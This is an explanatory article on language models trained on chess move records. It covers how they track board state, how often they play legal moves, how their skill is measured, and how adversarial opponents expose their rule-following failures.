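# Board state, legality and player skill in chess-trained language models

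## What are chess language models, and what do their inputs leave out?

Chess language models are neural networks trained on written records of chess games, much as the network behind a chatbot is trained on prose. The simplest kind, the move-string model, receives only the moves, with no board, list of rules or instruction to win. It is trained only to predict what comes next in the record.

Chess suits this kind of study because a short program can compute, after any sequence of moves, where every piece stands and which moves are legal. Researchers can then compare a network's behaviour, and the numbers inside it, with the correct answer. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game for this reason, since ordinary text seldom allows such a check. The comparison bears on a wider dispute about whether networks that predict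 text merely store surface patterns or also form an internal model of whatever produced the text.

Other chess networks are given more information. A board-input network takes the current position directly, and an engine-distilled network learns to reproduce the moves or evaluations of a chess engine, a program that plays by calculation.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, the units its designers split text into. A token may be a word, a single letter or, in chess, the name of a square. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. At each point in each game, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce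 it. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

Such a model plays chess by continuing the record of a game. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) describes the procedure for the 2021 model, which writes a move as two squares. The program runs the model once to get the starting square, appends that square to the record, and runs the model again to get the destination. The result is the most likely next move, which may not be the best one.

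Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's vector as a residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

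Each layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

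In these models, information passes between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones, so anything the network computes about the board has to come from earlier moves in this way. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can also add a vector to the stream at a middle layer and see how this affects the predicted move.

### One opening in three notations

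Players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. Here are three moves by each player, and the position they lead to:

- PGN: `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6`
- UCI: `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`
- FEN: `r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4`

PGN, the standard text format for games, records a move as the piece's letter (N for knight, none for a pawn) and the destination square. UCI, devised for communication between chess programs, gives the starting and destination squares. FEN describes a single position and contains no moves. It lists the rows from the eighth to the first, with uppercase letters for White's pieces, lowercase for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields record that it is White's turn, both players may still castle on either side, no en passant capture is available, no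 moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the next move is move 4.

Suppose White now moves the bishop on f1 to b5. In PGN the move is "Bb5", which omits the starting square. To recover it, a reader has to know that White's bishops are on c1 and f1, and that only the one on f1 travels on squares of b5's colour. In UCI the move is "f1b5", which omits the piece, and a queen going from f1 to b5 would be written the same way. The reader has to work out from the earlier moves, none of which touched f1, that the original bishop is still there.

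Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI because it lets a tester check where a model predicts a particular piece will move. In PGN, a move that begins with "B" could belong to either bishop. In UCI, "f1" identifies the bishop on that square, whose legal destinations here are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model's top prediction is g1, it has apparently failed to treat the piece as a bishop. If it is g2, the model has apparently failed to account for White's own pawn on that square.

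PGN is brief, but it contains hints about the board. It marks captures with "x", check with "+" and checkmate with "#". When two pieces of the same type could go to the same square, it adds a letter or digit to separate them, but only if both moves are legal. The spelling of one piece's move can therefore depend on whether another piece is free to move. The *PGN-Standard* gives the example of white knights on c3 and g1 that both attack e2. Moving the g1 knight there is normally written "Nge2", but if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to a king on e1, the correct text is "Ne2".

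UCI has almost none of this. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that it has no explicit mark for castling, check or checkmate. It marks only promotion, as in "a7a8q", where a pawn moves from a7 to a8 and becomes a queen. Castling on White's king's side is written "e1g1", which records only the king's move, so the reader has to infer that the rook moves to f1.

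Many different games can reach the position above, and the FEN line is the same for all of them. It therefore doesn't show how often the position has occurred before, which matters for draws by repetition, or how well the two sides have been playing.

### What a legal move depends on

Whether a move is legal depends mostly on where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, but four rules complicate this. Castling, the joint move of king and rook, is allowed only if neither piece has moved earlier in the game, so it can be legal on one board and illegal on another that looks identical. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, as though that pawn had advanced only one, but the capture must be made on the next move. A player in check must end the check at once. A pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack, may not leave the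 line of the attack.

| Fact | PGN moves | UCI moves | FEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | Follows from all earlier moves | Follows from all earlier moves | Given |
| Side to move | Follows from move numbers and order | Follows from the order | Given |
| Castling rights | Follow from the whole history of kings and rooks | Follow from the whole history of kings and rooks | Given |
| En passant | Follows from the last move and the placement | Follows from the last move and the placement | Target square given |
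| Check | Marked on the checking move | Reader must compute it | Reader must compute it |
| Pins | Reader must compute them; the spelling sometimes reflects one | Reader must compute them | Reader must compute them |

Toshniwal and colleagues also measured how leaving out the piece type affects prediction. In some training runs they inserted the piece letter before a move at random, so that "g1f3" sometimes became "N" followed by the two squares, and they then tested on plain UCI. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely moves the model is choosing among. The extra letters cut perplexity from 23.6 to 15.9 with 15,000 training games, but only from 7.7 to 7.4 with 200,000. The most likely explanation is that a network trained on enough games learns to infer most of the missing information.

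### From chess to Othello and back

The 2021 model had the same design as GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer language model, but started from random weights. The researchers trained it on sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million good-quality games. Each square was one token. The model learned to choose legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers examined only its predictions, not its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a game.

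*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to Othello, a simpler game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. Sixty squares are playable, so sixty tokens cover every move. The model, Othello-GPT, had 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other on about 140,000 games between human players. The random-game version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the human-game version.

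Memorisation could not explain the low figure. The researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games, and the retrained model still erred only 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the board from the model's activations, and altered the activations to see whether the predicted moves changed to match. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that a linear probe suffices if it describes discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven also recover the layout of the board.

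The best probe on the random-game model misread 1.7% of squares, while the best on the human-game model misread 9.4%. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, saw this as a serious limit on the finding, because real data rarely comes from uniform sampling. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, he notes that nobody can produce computer code by drawing at random from a tree of all possible code. Karvonen suspected that the human-game model had seen too few games. Chess offered a way to test this, because billions of recorded games are online.

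Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models, called Chess-GPT, on 16 million games from Lichess, a free online chess server that publishes its games. This dataset was 120 times the size of the main collection of human Othello games. The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

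Unlike random games, games between people also have players of differing strength. A beginner and a master make different moves in the same position, so a network that picks up signs of skill from the earlier moves can predict the next one better. Davis and Sukthankar note that the 2021 model plays stronger moves when the game so far resembles strong play, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes the same tendency in models trained on PGN. The Lichess files list both players' ratings, so researchers can test whether a model's activations reflect them.

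Human players avoid terrible moves almost as reliably as illegal ones, so a model trained only on their games has little evidence to tell the two apart. Balogh and Jelasity therefore train some of their models to predict every legal move at once instead of the single move played. They also use random legal games, because earlier studies, including the one on Othello, found that models learn the rules better from random games than from expert ones.

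### The main models compared

Chess-GPT differs from the 2021 model in both its data and its tokenization. Each character of the PGN string is a token, and 32 distinct characters are enough to write a whole game. One move therefore spans several tokens, and at some of them the board state is not clearly defined. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of the "f" in "Nf3", which falls partway through a move, and measures the board state only at the full stops in the string. The input holds at most 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns.

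In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) returned to UCI and one token per square, but used far more data, the 94 million games that Lichess users played in June 2023. These were fast games, with up to five minutes a player, and some included computer players.

Balogh and Jelasity built the widest set, 24 models with the same design and 86 million parameters each. They trained one model for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contain random legal games. The other three are games from Millionbase, the Lichess games that Karvonen used, and 8 million games in which the engine Stockfish played White. One training method is plain next-token prediction. The other three teach the model the full set of legal continuations, the position, or both, so only six of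 the 24 are move-string models in the strict sense.

| Model | Layers and vector size | Training games | Notation and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues, 2021 | 12 layers, 768 | Up to 200,000, Millionbase | UCI, one token per square |
| Chess-GPT, Karvonen, 2024 | 8 or 16 layers, 512 | 16 million, Lichess | PGN, one token per character |
| Davis and colleagues, 2026 | 12 layers, 768 | 94 million, Lichess | UCI, one token per square |
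| Balogh and Jelasity, 2026 | 12 layers, 768 | 500,000 to 16 million: random, human or engine games | UCI, one token per square |

*Chess-World-Model* (2026) presents a benchmark of 10 million games in which the training target is the exact board. It tests how well an architecture can track a position when trained to do so, but gives no evidence on whether tracking arises without that training.

### Elo ratings, Lichess and Stockfish

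Claims about player skill rest on the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A single rating means little by itself. The difference between two ratings gives the score to expect when the players meet, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For player A against player B,

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. After each game the rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one.

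The formula uses only rating differences, so the scales of two separate groups of players can be offset from each other. Lichess ratings appear to be higher than those on other sites, by a few hundred points according to many players cited by Karvonen. Lichess also computes its ratings with Glicko-2, a relative of Elo's system, although the chess-model papers call them Elo ratings. A model that "plays at 1300" on another scale may therefore not match a 1300-rated player on Lichess.

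To measure the models' skill, researchers mostly use Stockfish, a free engine that searches many moves ahead and at full strength plays far better than any human. Its weakest setting, level 0, has an official rating of 1,320. That rating comes from games with 120 seconds a move, which is too slow for experiments that need thousands of games, so Karvonen allowed 0.1 seconds and tested how much this weakened the engine. Over 1,000 games, level 0 with 0.1 seconds a move scored 45% against level 0 with 10 seconds. By the formula above, that is a deficit of about 35 points, so Karvonen's estimate of roughly 1,300 is reasonable. The same shortcut would be misleading at higher levels, where cutting the thinking time weakens Stockfish considerably.

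## How often do these models play legal moves?

Recent move-string models choose a legal move more than 99% of the time. The 2021 model, trained on far fewer games, did so about 98% of the time. But researchers measure legality in several ways, and a model's first choice can be legal almost every time even when many of its other likely choices are not.

### Using the notation as the test

Toshniwal and colleagues tested their model by stopping a game record halfway through a move. For example, if the record is the opening from the previous section, `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`, followed by the token "f1", the model is correct when its most probable next token is one of the five squares the bishop on f1 can legally move to: e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A random guess among the 64 squares would be correct 8% of the time.

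This kind of prompt requires neither access to the network's activations nor a second classifier trained to read them, whose complexity can affect the conclusions. However, it tests several abilities at once, since a correct answer requires the network to identify the piece on f1, how it moves and what blocks it.

To test piece location separately, the researchers used the models they had trained with piece letters inserted at random. A tester can end the prompt with "N" and check whether the model gives the square of one of White's knights, here f3 or b1. The earlier moves in the prompt contain no piece letters, so the model still has to track the pieces unaided. The researchers tried insertion rates from 5% to 100% and found that 25% worked best for the two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. Higher rates make the training text less like the test text, and lower ones probably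 give too little information.

The model must name a destination square in two of the four tasks and a starting square in the other two. Each pair has one task for the piece the player actually moved next and one for another piece that could legally move.

| Task | Last token of the prompt | Legal answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Destination, piece the player moved | f1 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
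| Destination, another movable piece | f3 | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
| Location, piece type the player moved | B | f1, c1 |
| Location, another movable piece type | N | f3, b1 |

The test set had 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game whose opening moves did not appear in the training data. The researchers left out pawns, whose movements are limited. The table gives the percentage of legal answers. The destination columns come from models trained on plain UCI, and the location columns from models trained with random letters.

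| Training games | Destination, moved piece | Destination, other piece | Location, moved type | Location, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

When trained on 200,000 games, the model locates pieces almost perfectly, and most of its remaining errors concern where a piece may go. The random letters raised the first destination score from 74.0% to 88.4% with 15,000 training games, but made little difference with 200,000 (97.0% against 97.7%).

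These scores count only the model's first choice. R-precision measures whether the model also ranks the other legal squares highly. If a piece has R legal destinations, R-precision is the share of the model's R most probable squares that are legal. The bishop on f1 has five legal destinations, so a model with four legal squares among its top five scores 80%. With 200,000 training games, the average was 85.6% for the piece the player moved and 83.8% for other pieces, even though the model's first choice was nearly always legal.

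### Which rules the errors break

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal destinations by cause. In some cases, the piece on the starting square could never move that way, which suggests the model had lost track of which piece was there. In others, another piece blocked the path, as when a bishop on e4 tries to reach b7 past a pawn on c6. In the rest, the move left the player's own king in check.

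| Errors per 1,000 prompts | Wrong piece type | Blocked path | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 games, moved piece | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 200,000 games, moved piece | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 games, other piece | 4 | 26 | 49 |

More data almost eliminated the first kind of error but reduced the other two more slowly. Those two depend on the positions of several pieces at once, which the network has to derive from the moves.

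Of the 49 errors in the last cell, 31 were moves in which a king that was not in check moved onto an attacked square. Another 16 occurred when the king was already in check and the prompt asked for a move by a different piece. There were only 33 such prompts, so the model failed on almost half of them. In one, Black's queen on c8 had a single legal move, to c7, where it would be attacked, and the model chose c6.

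Davis and colleagues trained a later model on far more games, and its rare illegal moves came mostly in a different situation, just after a pawn promotion. They attribute this to rarity, since promotions happen in only a third of games and the token that records them makes up roughly one token in a thousand. They compare the problem to the trouble language models have with rare words. The promotion token also breaks the usual alternation of starting and destination squares, which may add to the difficulty. The 2021 test could not have exposed this weakness because it contained no pawn moves.

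### Legal-move rates across models

The later studies mostly report a legal-move rate, the share of a model's chosen moves that are legal.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Legal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues, 200,000 games | Destinations for a given starting square | 97.7 |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers | Moves | 99.6 |
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | Moves | 99.8 |
| Davis and colleagues | Recommended moves in held-out games | 99.9 |
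| Balogh and Jelasity, small training sets | Moves | 94.65 to 96.71 |
| Balogh and Jelasity, large training sets | Moves | 99.75 to 99.98 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the test positions differ and the test in the first row gives the model half of each move. Training data still has a clear effect. Balogh and Jelasity kept the network's design fixed and found a gap of three to five points between small and large training sets. Davis and colleagues used 470 times as many games as the 2021 study.

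Memorisation does not explain the high rates of legal moves. Karvonen randomly sampled 100 games played by Chess-GPT and found that by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data.

Karvonen also sampled moves according to the models' probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. With five samples from each of 5,000 positions, 99.9% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal, as were 99.8% of the 8-layer model's. The high rate therefore extends beyond each model's top choice, at least to other moves with reasonably high probability.

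### Illegal moves and bad moves

Moves that the model considers unlikely are harder to judge, because real games contain little evidence about them. In the example position, the bishop on f1 can legally go to a6, but players rarely move it there because Black's b-pawn would capture it. It can't legally go to g2, where White has a pawn, so that move never appears in real games.

The training penalty barely separates the two. Over many games that pass through one position, the average penalty is

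$$-\sum_m p_m \log q_m$$

where $p_m$ is the fraction of players who chose move $m$ and $q_m$ is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match those fractions. A move that nobody plays has $p_m = 0$ and drops out of the sum, so giving it probability costs something only because less remains for the other moves. Putting 0.1% on the illegal square g2 raises the penalty by about 0.001. Putting 0.1% on a legal blunder that nobody plays raises it by the same amount.

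This accounts for much of the pattern in the 2021 results. Scores were lower for pieces that the player had not chosen to move, since some of those pieces had no sensible move available. R-precision was also well below the first-choice score, because a model scores 100% on the bishop only if it ranks a6, a legal but hopeless move, above every illegal square.

Balogh and Jelasity's alternative training target removes the ambiguity. It spreads the probability evenly over the squares that hold a movable piece for the first token of a move, and over the chosen piece's legal destinations for the second. In this case, a6 and b5 each get 0.2 and g2 gets 0. Models trained this way receive direct evidence about bad but legal moves, though an opponent who picks moves to provoke errors can still force them to make illegal moves.

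### Legal move probability mass

A legal-move rate treats a model that is almost certain of a legal move the same as one that only just prefers it to an illegal one. Davis and colleagues proposed a finer measure, legal move probability mass. For a position $B$, let $G_B$ be the set of tokens that form part of a legal move, and let $y_v$ be the probability the model gives to token $v$. Then

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

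Suppose that after "f1" a model assigns probability 0.55 to b5, 0.25 to c4, 0.10 to e2, 0.04 to d3, 0.01 to a6 and the remaining 0.05 to illegal squares. Its first choice is legal and counts as a success in the legal-move rate. The legal mass is 0.95, so a token sampled from these probabilities would be illegal one time in twenty.

The model of Davis and colleagues averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.016, but their positions were at most 35 tokens into the game, or about 17 moves counting both players. Few pawns have promoted by then, so the figure leaves out the stage where this model makes most of its errors. The measure also doesn't test whether a model can identify every legal square. A model that put all its probability on b5 would score 1 without showing anything about the other four legal squares. R-precision would detect that.

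The probability a model puts on legal moves can also show a gap that a ranking of moves does not. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on Lichess games but left replies to check, about 7% of the tokens, out of the training loss. These moves stayed in the input text, so the models read them without being trained to predict them. The researchers tested a model with 64 million parameters on 8,313 positions in which the side to move was in check. It put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for a model trained on every move.

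It was much better at ranking the legal replies. When at least two were available, its top-ranked reply matched the player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model had learned fairly well which replies people prefer, but not that a check must be answered. When the researchers restored the missing examples, the model shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, using less than 1% of the data needed to learn this from scratch. Its ranking of the legal replies did not change.

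Models also seem to learn the rule about check separately for different kinds of check. Marosi and Antal showed 3,072 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked, to a smaller model trained only on games without checks. Its legal mass on other knight checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90, but in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. This is a single training run, but the result would be expected if the network learned separate habits for separate situations instead of one general rule about the king.

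### Comparing whole sets of legal moves

A single next move shows only part of what a model has inferred about a position. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that covers the whole range of moves a position allows. A model reads the moves of a game and writes out the resulting position in FEN. A program then generates random legal sequences of a few moves from the written position, and precision is the share of these that are also legal from the true position. Recall is the share of sequences generated from the true position that are also legal from the written one.

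The test is meant to weigh mistakes by their consequences. A board with one king missing is correct on 63 of 64 squares, over 98%, but no normal game can continue from it. Longer sequences make the test stricter. If each further move has a probability $p$ of being legal in both positions, a sequence of $m$ moves is legal in both with probability $p^m$. At 0.88 per move, the probability for four moves is 0.60.

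Harang and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, using 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. With four-move sequences, precision was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. Randomly chosen boards scored about 0.0008 after five moves. GPT-4o could still name a legal next move almost every time, so a model can play legally while giving a badly mistaken account of the board. The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and a model that fails to write out a position may still have a usable representation of it.

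A move-string model cannot take this test directly because it outputs only moves, but the networks in *Chess-World-Model* could because they are trained to predict the position itself.

### Rewarding legal moves

Even if 99.8% of a model's moves are legal, a noticeable share of its games would include an illegal one. If errors were independent, the model would complete 40 moves without an illegal one 92% of the time, and 90 moves 84% of the time.

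*Mixture of Masters* measures legality per game. The project further trained ten copies of Karvonen's 16-layer model, each on one grandmaster's games. It then joined five of the copies into one network, with a learned component that selects two of them at each stage of the computation. In games against Stockfish level 0, where an illegal move meant immediate loss, the ten copies got through about 78% to 87% of games without one. A per-move legality rate of 99.8% would produce roughly the same result over a long game.

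The team tried to improve this with reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts a model according to a score for its own outputs. For each position the model produced eight candidate moves, and a program scored each one:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the move is legal} \\ 0.5 - d & \text{if it is well written but illegal} \\ -1 & \text{if it is not valid PGN} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the edit distance to the nearest legal move (the number of characters that would have to change), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model wrote "Nf6" where "Ne6" was legal, one of the three characters would be wrong and the score would be about 0.17. This partial credit gives a smoother training signal than a yes-or-no reward. The team did not reward strong moves, because that would have pushed all ten copies towards the same style.

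Every copy's average score rose during training. The averages started between −0.60 and −0.28 and ended between 0.01 and 0.50. Under this formula, an average of −0.60 means that at most a fifth of the candidates were legal, so the sampling during training must have produced far more errors than normal play does.

This training had a modest effect on actual games. Legality improved for nine of the ten copies, but wins against Stockfish fell for eight of them and draws rose for all ten. The team interprets the change in results as a shift towards caution. With a draw counted as half a win, as in the Elo system, the five copies used in the final network averaged 64.1 points per 100 games before the training and 63.6 after it.

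Blocking illegal moves helped much more. When a program restricted each copy to legal moves during play, the average score rose from 64.1 to 77.1, so illegal moves had accounted for about 13 lost points per 100 games. Both methods together gave 77.5, a further gain well within the three-to-five-point variation between repeated runs without the restriction.

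## Do the models follow the rules in positions unlike their training games?

No move-string model tested so far follows the rules in every position that a legal game can reach. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that chooses legal moves to provoke an illegal reply, and it succeeded against all 24 of their models. The better of these models choose a legal move at least 99.75% of the time in held-out games, but those games come from the same source as the training games, while the opponent can steer play into unfamiliar positions.

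### What soundness requires

A model is sound if it never produces an illegal continuation after any legal sequence of moves. Let $s$ be a legal sequence, $W(s)$ the set of legal continuations and $m(s)$ the continuation that the model chooses. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing$$

The condition on $W(s)$ excludes games that are already over. The definition covers every legal game, including ones that no two people would play. One counterexample is enough to refute soundness, which no amount of successful play can prove.

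Soundness does not require completeness, which is the ability to produce every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity leave completeness aside because earlier theoretical work showed that, even for simple formal languages, no learning method is guaranteed to recover a model that is both sound and complete from examples alone. Soundness alone is possible under reasonable assumptions.

### An opponent that looks one move ahead

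The opponent plays White and the model plays Black. Each game starts from one of 1,000 openings of 10 moves, taken from the model's own training data. Black always plays the model's most probable continuation. The opponent chooses each of its moves in four steps:

1. It lists White's legal moves.
2. For each of them, it runs the model on the game so far plus that move, and obtains the probability of every possible reply.
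3. It discards the legal replies and notes the probability of the likeliest illegal one.
4. It plays the move for which that probability is highest.

In symbols, the opponent plays the legal move $a$ that maximises

$$f(a) = \max_{b \notin W(s,a)} M(b \mid s, a)$$

where $M(b \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the model gives to reply $b$ after the sequence $s$ and the move $a$.

Suppose the opponent, playing White, has three legal moves, and the model's most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 5% and 31%. The opponent plays the third move. If the model's most likely legal reply has a probability of 40%, the model plays it and the opponent tries again on the next turn. If that probability is 25%, the model plays the illegal move and the game ends.

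Balogh and Jelasity compared this look-ahead opponent with simpler ones. One plays random legal moves. Another plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, to lead the game into unfamiliar territory. A third plays the legal move with the highest probability, so the model in effect plays both sides, with White's illegal moves ruled out. A fourth, which chose moves to cause errors in a probe that reads the board from the model's activations, was much weaker than the look-ahead opponent.

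The table gives the percentage of games in which models trained by next-token prediction on random legal games failed.

| Training games | Legal-move rate | Random moves | Least likely moves | Model's favourite moves | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 41.9 | 99.6 |
| 2 million | 99.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 40.8 | 99.9 |
| 10 million | 99.9 | 67.3 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 97.2 |

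The look-ahead opponent beats even the best of these models in 97% of games. Playing the least likely move works no better than playing at random, probably because the model barely distinguishes between most unlikely moves.

More training data helps, although the last column hardly shows it. Against the look-ahead opponent, games lasted 21 moves on average after the opening for the smallest training set and 52 for the largest. (Here and below, each player's move counts separately.)

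The 97% counts both illegal moves and false endings, in which the model predicts the end-of-game token while legal moves remain. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the look-ahead opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. With 500,000 training games, the figures were 84.2% and 15.3%. So with more data, illegal moves became much harder to provoke and false endings became more common. A false ending is still an error about the rules, since every random training game ended in checkmate, stalemate or a draw that the rules impose. For the model trained on 10 million games, 44.5% is a minimum for illegal moves, since some games that stopped at a false ending might have produced an illegal move later.

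Illegal moves made against the look-ahead opponent were more often errors about how pieces may move than those made against other opponents. Typically, the model moved a piece that was blocked or one that could not answer a check. Attempts to move a piece from an empty square, which would show that the model had lost track of the board, made up a smaller share. Models trained on random games made most of their illegal moves with the king, while next-token models trained on large sets of human or engine games made most of theirs with pawns.

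### Familiar and random openings

The model trained on 16 million Lichess games looked far more robust than the one trained on 10 million random games. It failed in about 39% of games against the look-ahead opponent and in 11% of games against random moves. The two models had almost the same legal-move rate (99.85% for the Lichess model and 99.86% for the random-games model), so this difference doesn't show up in the rate.

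Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model was benefiting from familiar positions. A model trained on human games concentrates its probability on a few sensible moves, which tend to keep the game close to its training games. The researchers therefore repeated the test with random legal openings that did not occur in the training data.

| Opening | Look-ahead | Random moves | Least likely moves | Model's favourite moves |
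|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 39 | 11 | 7 | 29 |
| 20 random moves | 67 | 24 | 17 | 20 |
| 40 random moves | 79 | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| 60 random moves | 86 | 50 | 37 | 35 |

After 60 random moves, the Lichess model failed almost as often as the random-game model had after familiar openings. Even an opponent that moved at random, using no information about the model, led it to make an error in half of these games. The researchers conclude that the model has not learned the general rules for how one position leads to the next. This is a reasonable reading of the trend, but they did not test familiar openings of 40 or 60 moves, so some of the increase in failures may come from starting later in the game.

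Skill is probably part of the explanation too, because a model that wins quickly has fewer chances to make a mistake. When the Lichess model played against random moves after a familiar opening, games lasted only 50 moves on average, and nine in ten ended without an error. Most of the games must have ended under the rules of chess, presumably with Black delivering checkmate.

The performance of networks that receive the board directly also depends on the positions in their training data. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, found that such a network made legal moves in only 28.3% of puzzle positions after training on engine games, compared with 98.5% to 99.5% when the training data included puzzles, but the set of engine positions was also about 240 times smaller. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports more favourable results,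 with high-quality moves on puzzles unlike the training data, although the models remained weaker than search programs in variants such as Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares.

### Failure after move 150

Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves (75 per player) from the training data. Many of the models, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves, played reliably up to about move 150 and then suddenly began to fail, although the rules stay the same. The researchers infer that the models have no abstract representation of the board that is independent of game length.

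Part of this has a simpler explanation in the design of the network. GPT-2, on which the 24 models are based, learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the vector for the token there. The vectors for places beyond the end of the longest training game are never trained, so they are essentially noise. A model that tracked the board perfectly could therefore still fail in longer games.

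The researchers' second set of 24 models helps separate the two explanations. These models follow the design of LLaMA, Meta's language model, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers instead of using a learned table. Some of them produced legal moves past move 150, most clearly those trained on the full set of legal moves. They still showed a strong bias towards the 150-move limit, and most of their errors came earlier. They were also slightly less sound than the GPT-2 models overall. The look-ahead opponent beat the LLaMA-style Lichess model in 66% of games after familiar openings. GPT-2's design therefore accounts for some of the sudden failure, but the general lack of soundness is not specific to GPT-2. Balogh and Jelasity have released all 48 networks in *chess-models*, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

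### Training on every legal move

One might expect training on the full set of legal moves, bad ones included, to make a model much sounder. The results are mixed.

Such models survived longer when trained on 10 million random games. Their average game against the look-ahead opponent lasted 81 moves after the opening, compared with 52 under next-token training. With 500,000 games there was no gain (19 moves, compared with 21). The legal-move rate of the Lichess model rose from 99.85% to 99.98%, the highest of all 24.

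Yet this same Lichess model failed in 91% of games against random moves, while the next-token version failed in 11%. The length limit is the most likely reason. A model trained to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves does not favor good ones, so its games can run long. Its games against random moves lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, and many must have run past move 150, where the model breaks down. Illegal moves and false endings account for only 17 of the 91 percentage points, which suggests that most of the failures were malformed output, as expected past the limit. The failure rates therefore understate how well these models know the rules within the range of their training games.

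Training the models to report the board as well, through a probe added during training, made a negligible difference to soundness.

### Does a search for failures matter for ordinary play?

An opponent that checks the model's own probabilities before every move plays very differently from a human. A determined search will probably find errors in any network trained on examples, and a finding of "not sound" is little evidence of how often a model errs in normal games. The legal-move rate is a better measure of that.

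Balogh and Jelasity reply that even a badly mistaken model can have a high legal-move rate. They also had each model play both sides of a game, continuing from a familiar opening. The Lichess next-token model failed in 43% of games, and the one trained on 10 million random games failed in 26%.

These figures overstate the problem. When White played the legal moves the model rated most likely, the Lichess model made an illegal move in only 3% of games and predicted a false ending in 21%. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, mostly because a player resigned, so a model trained on them can be expected to predict early endings. Under ordinary conditions, then, its illegal moves are about as rare as its legal-move rate implies.

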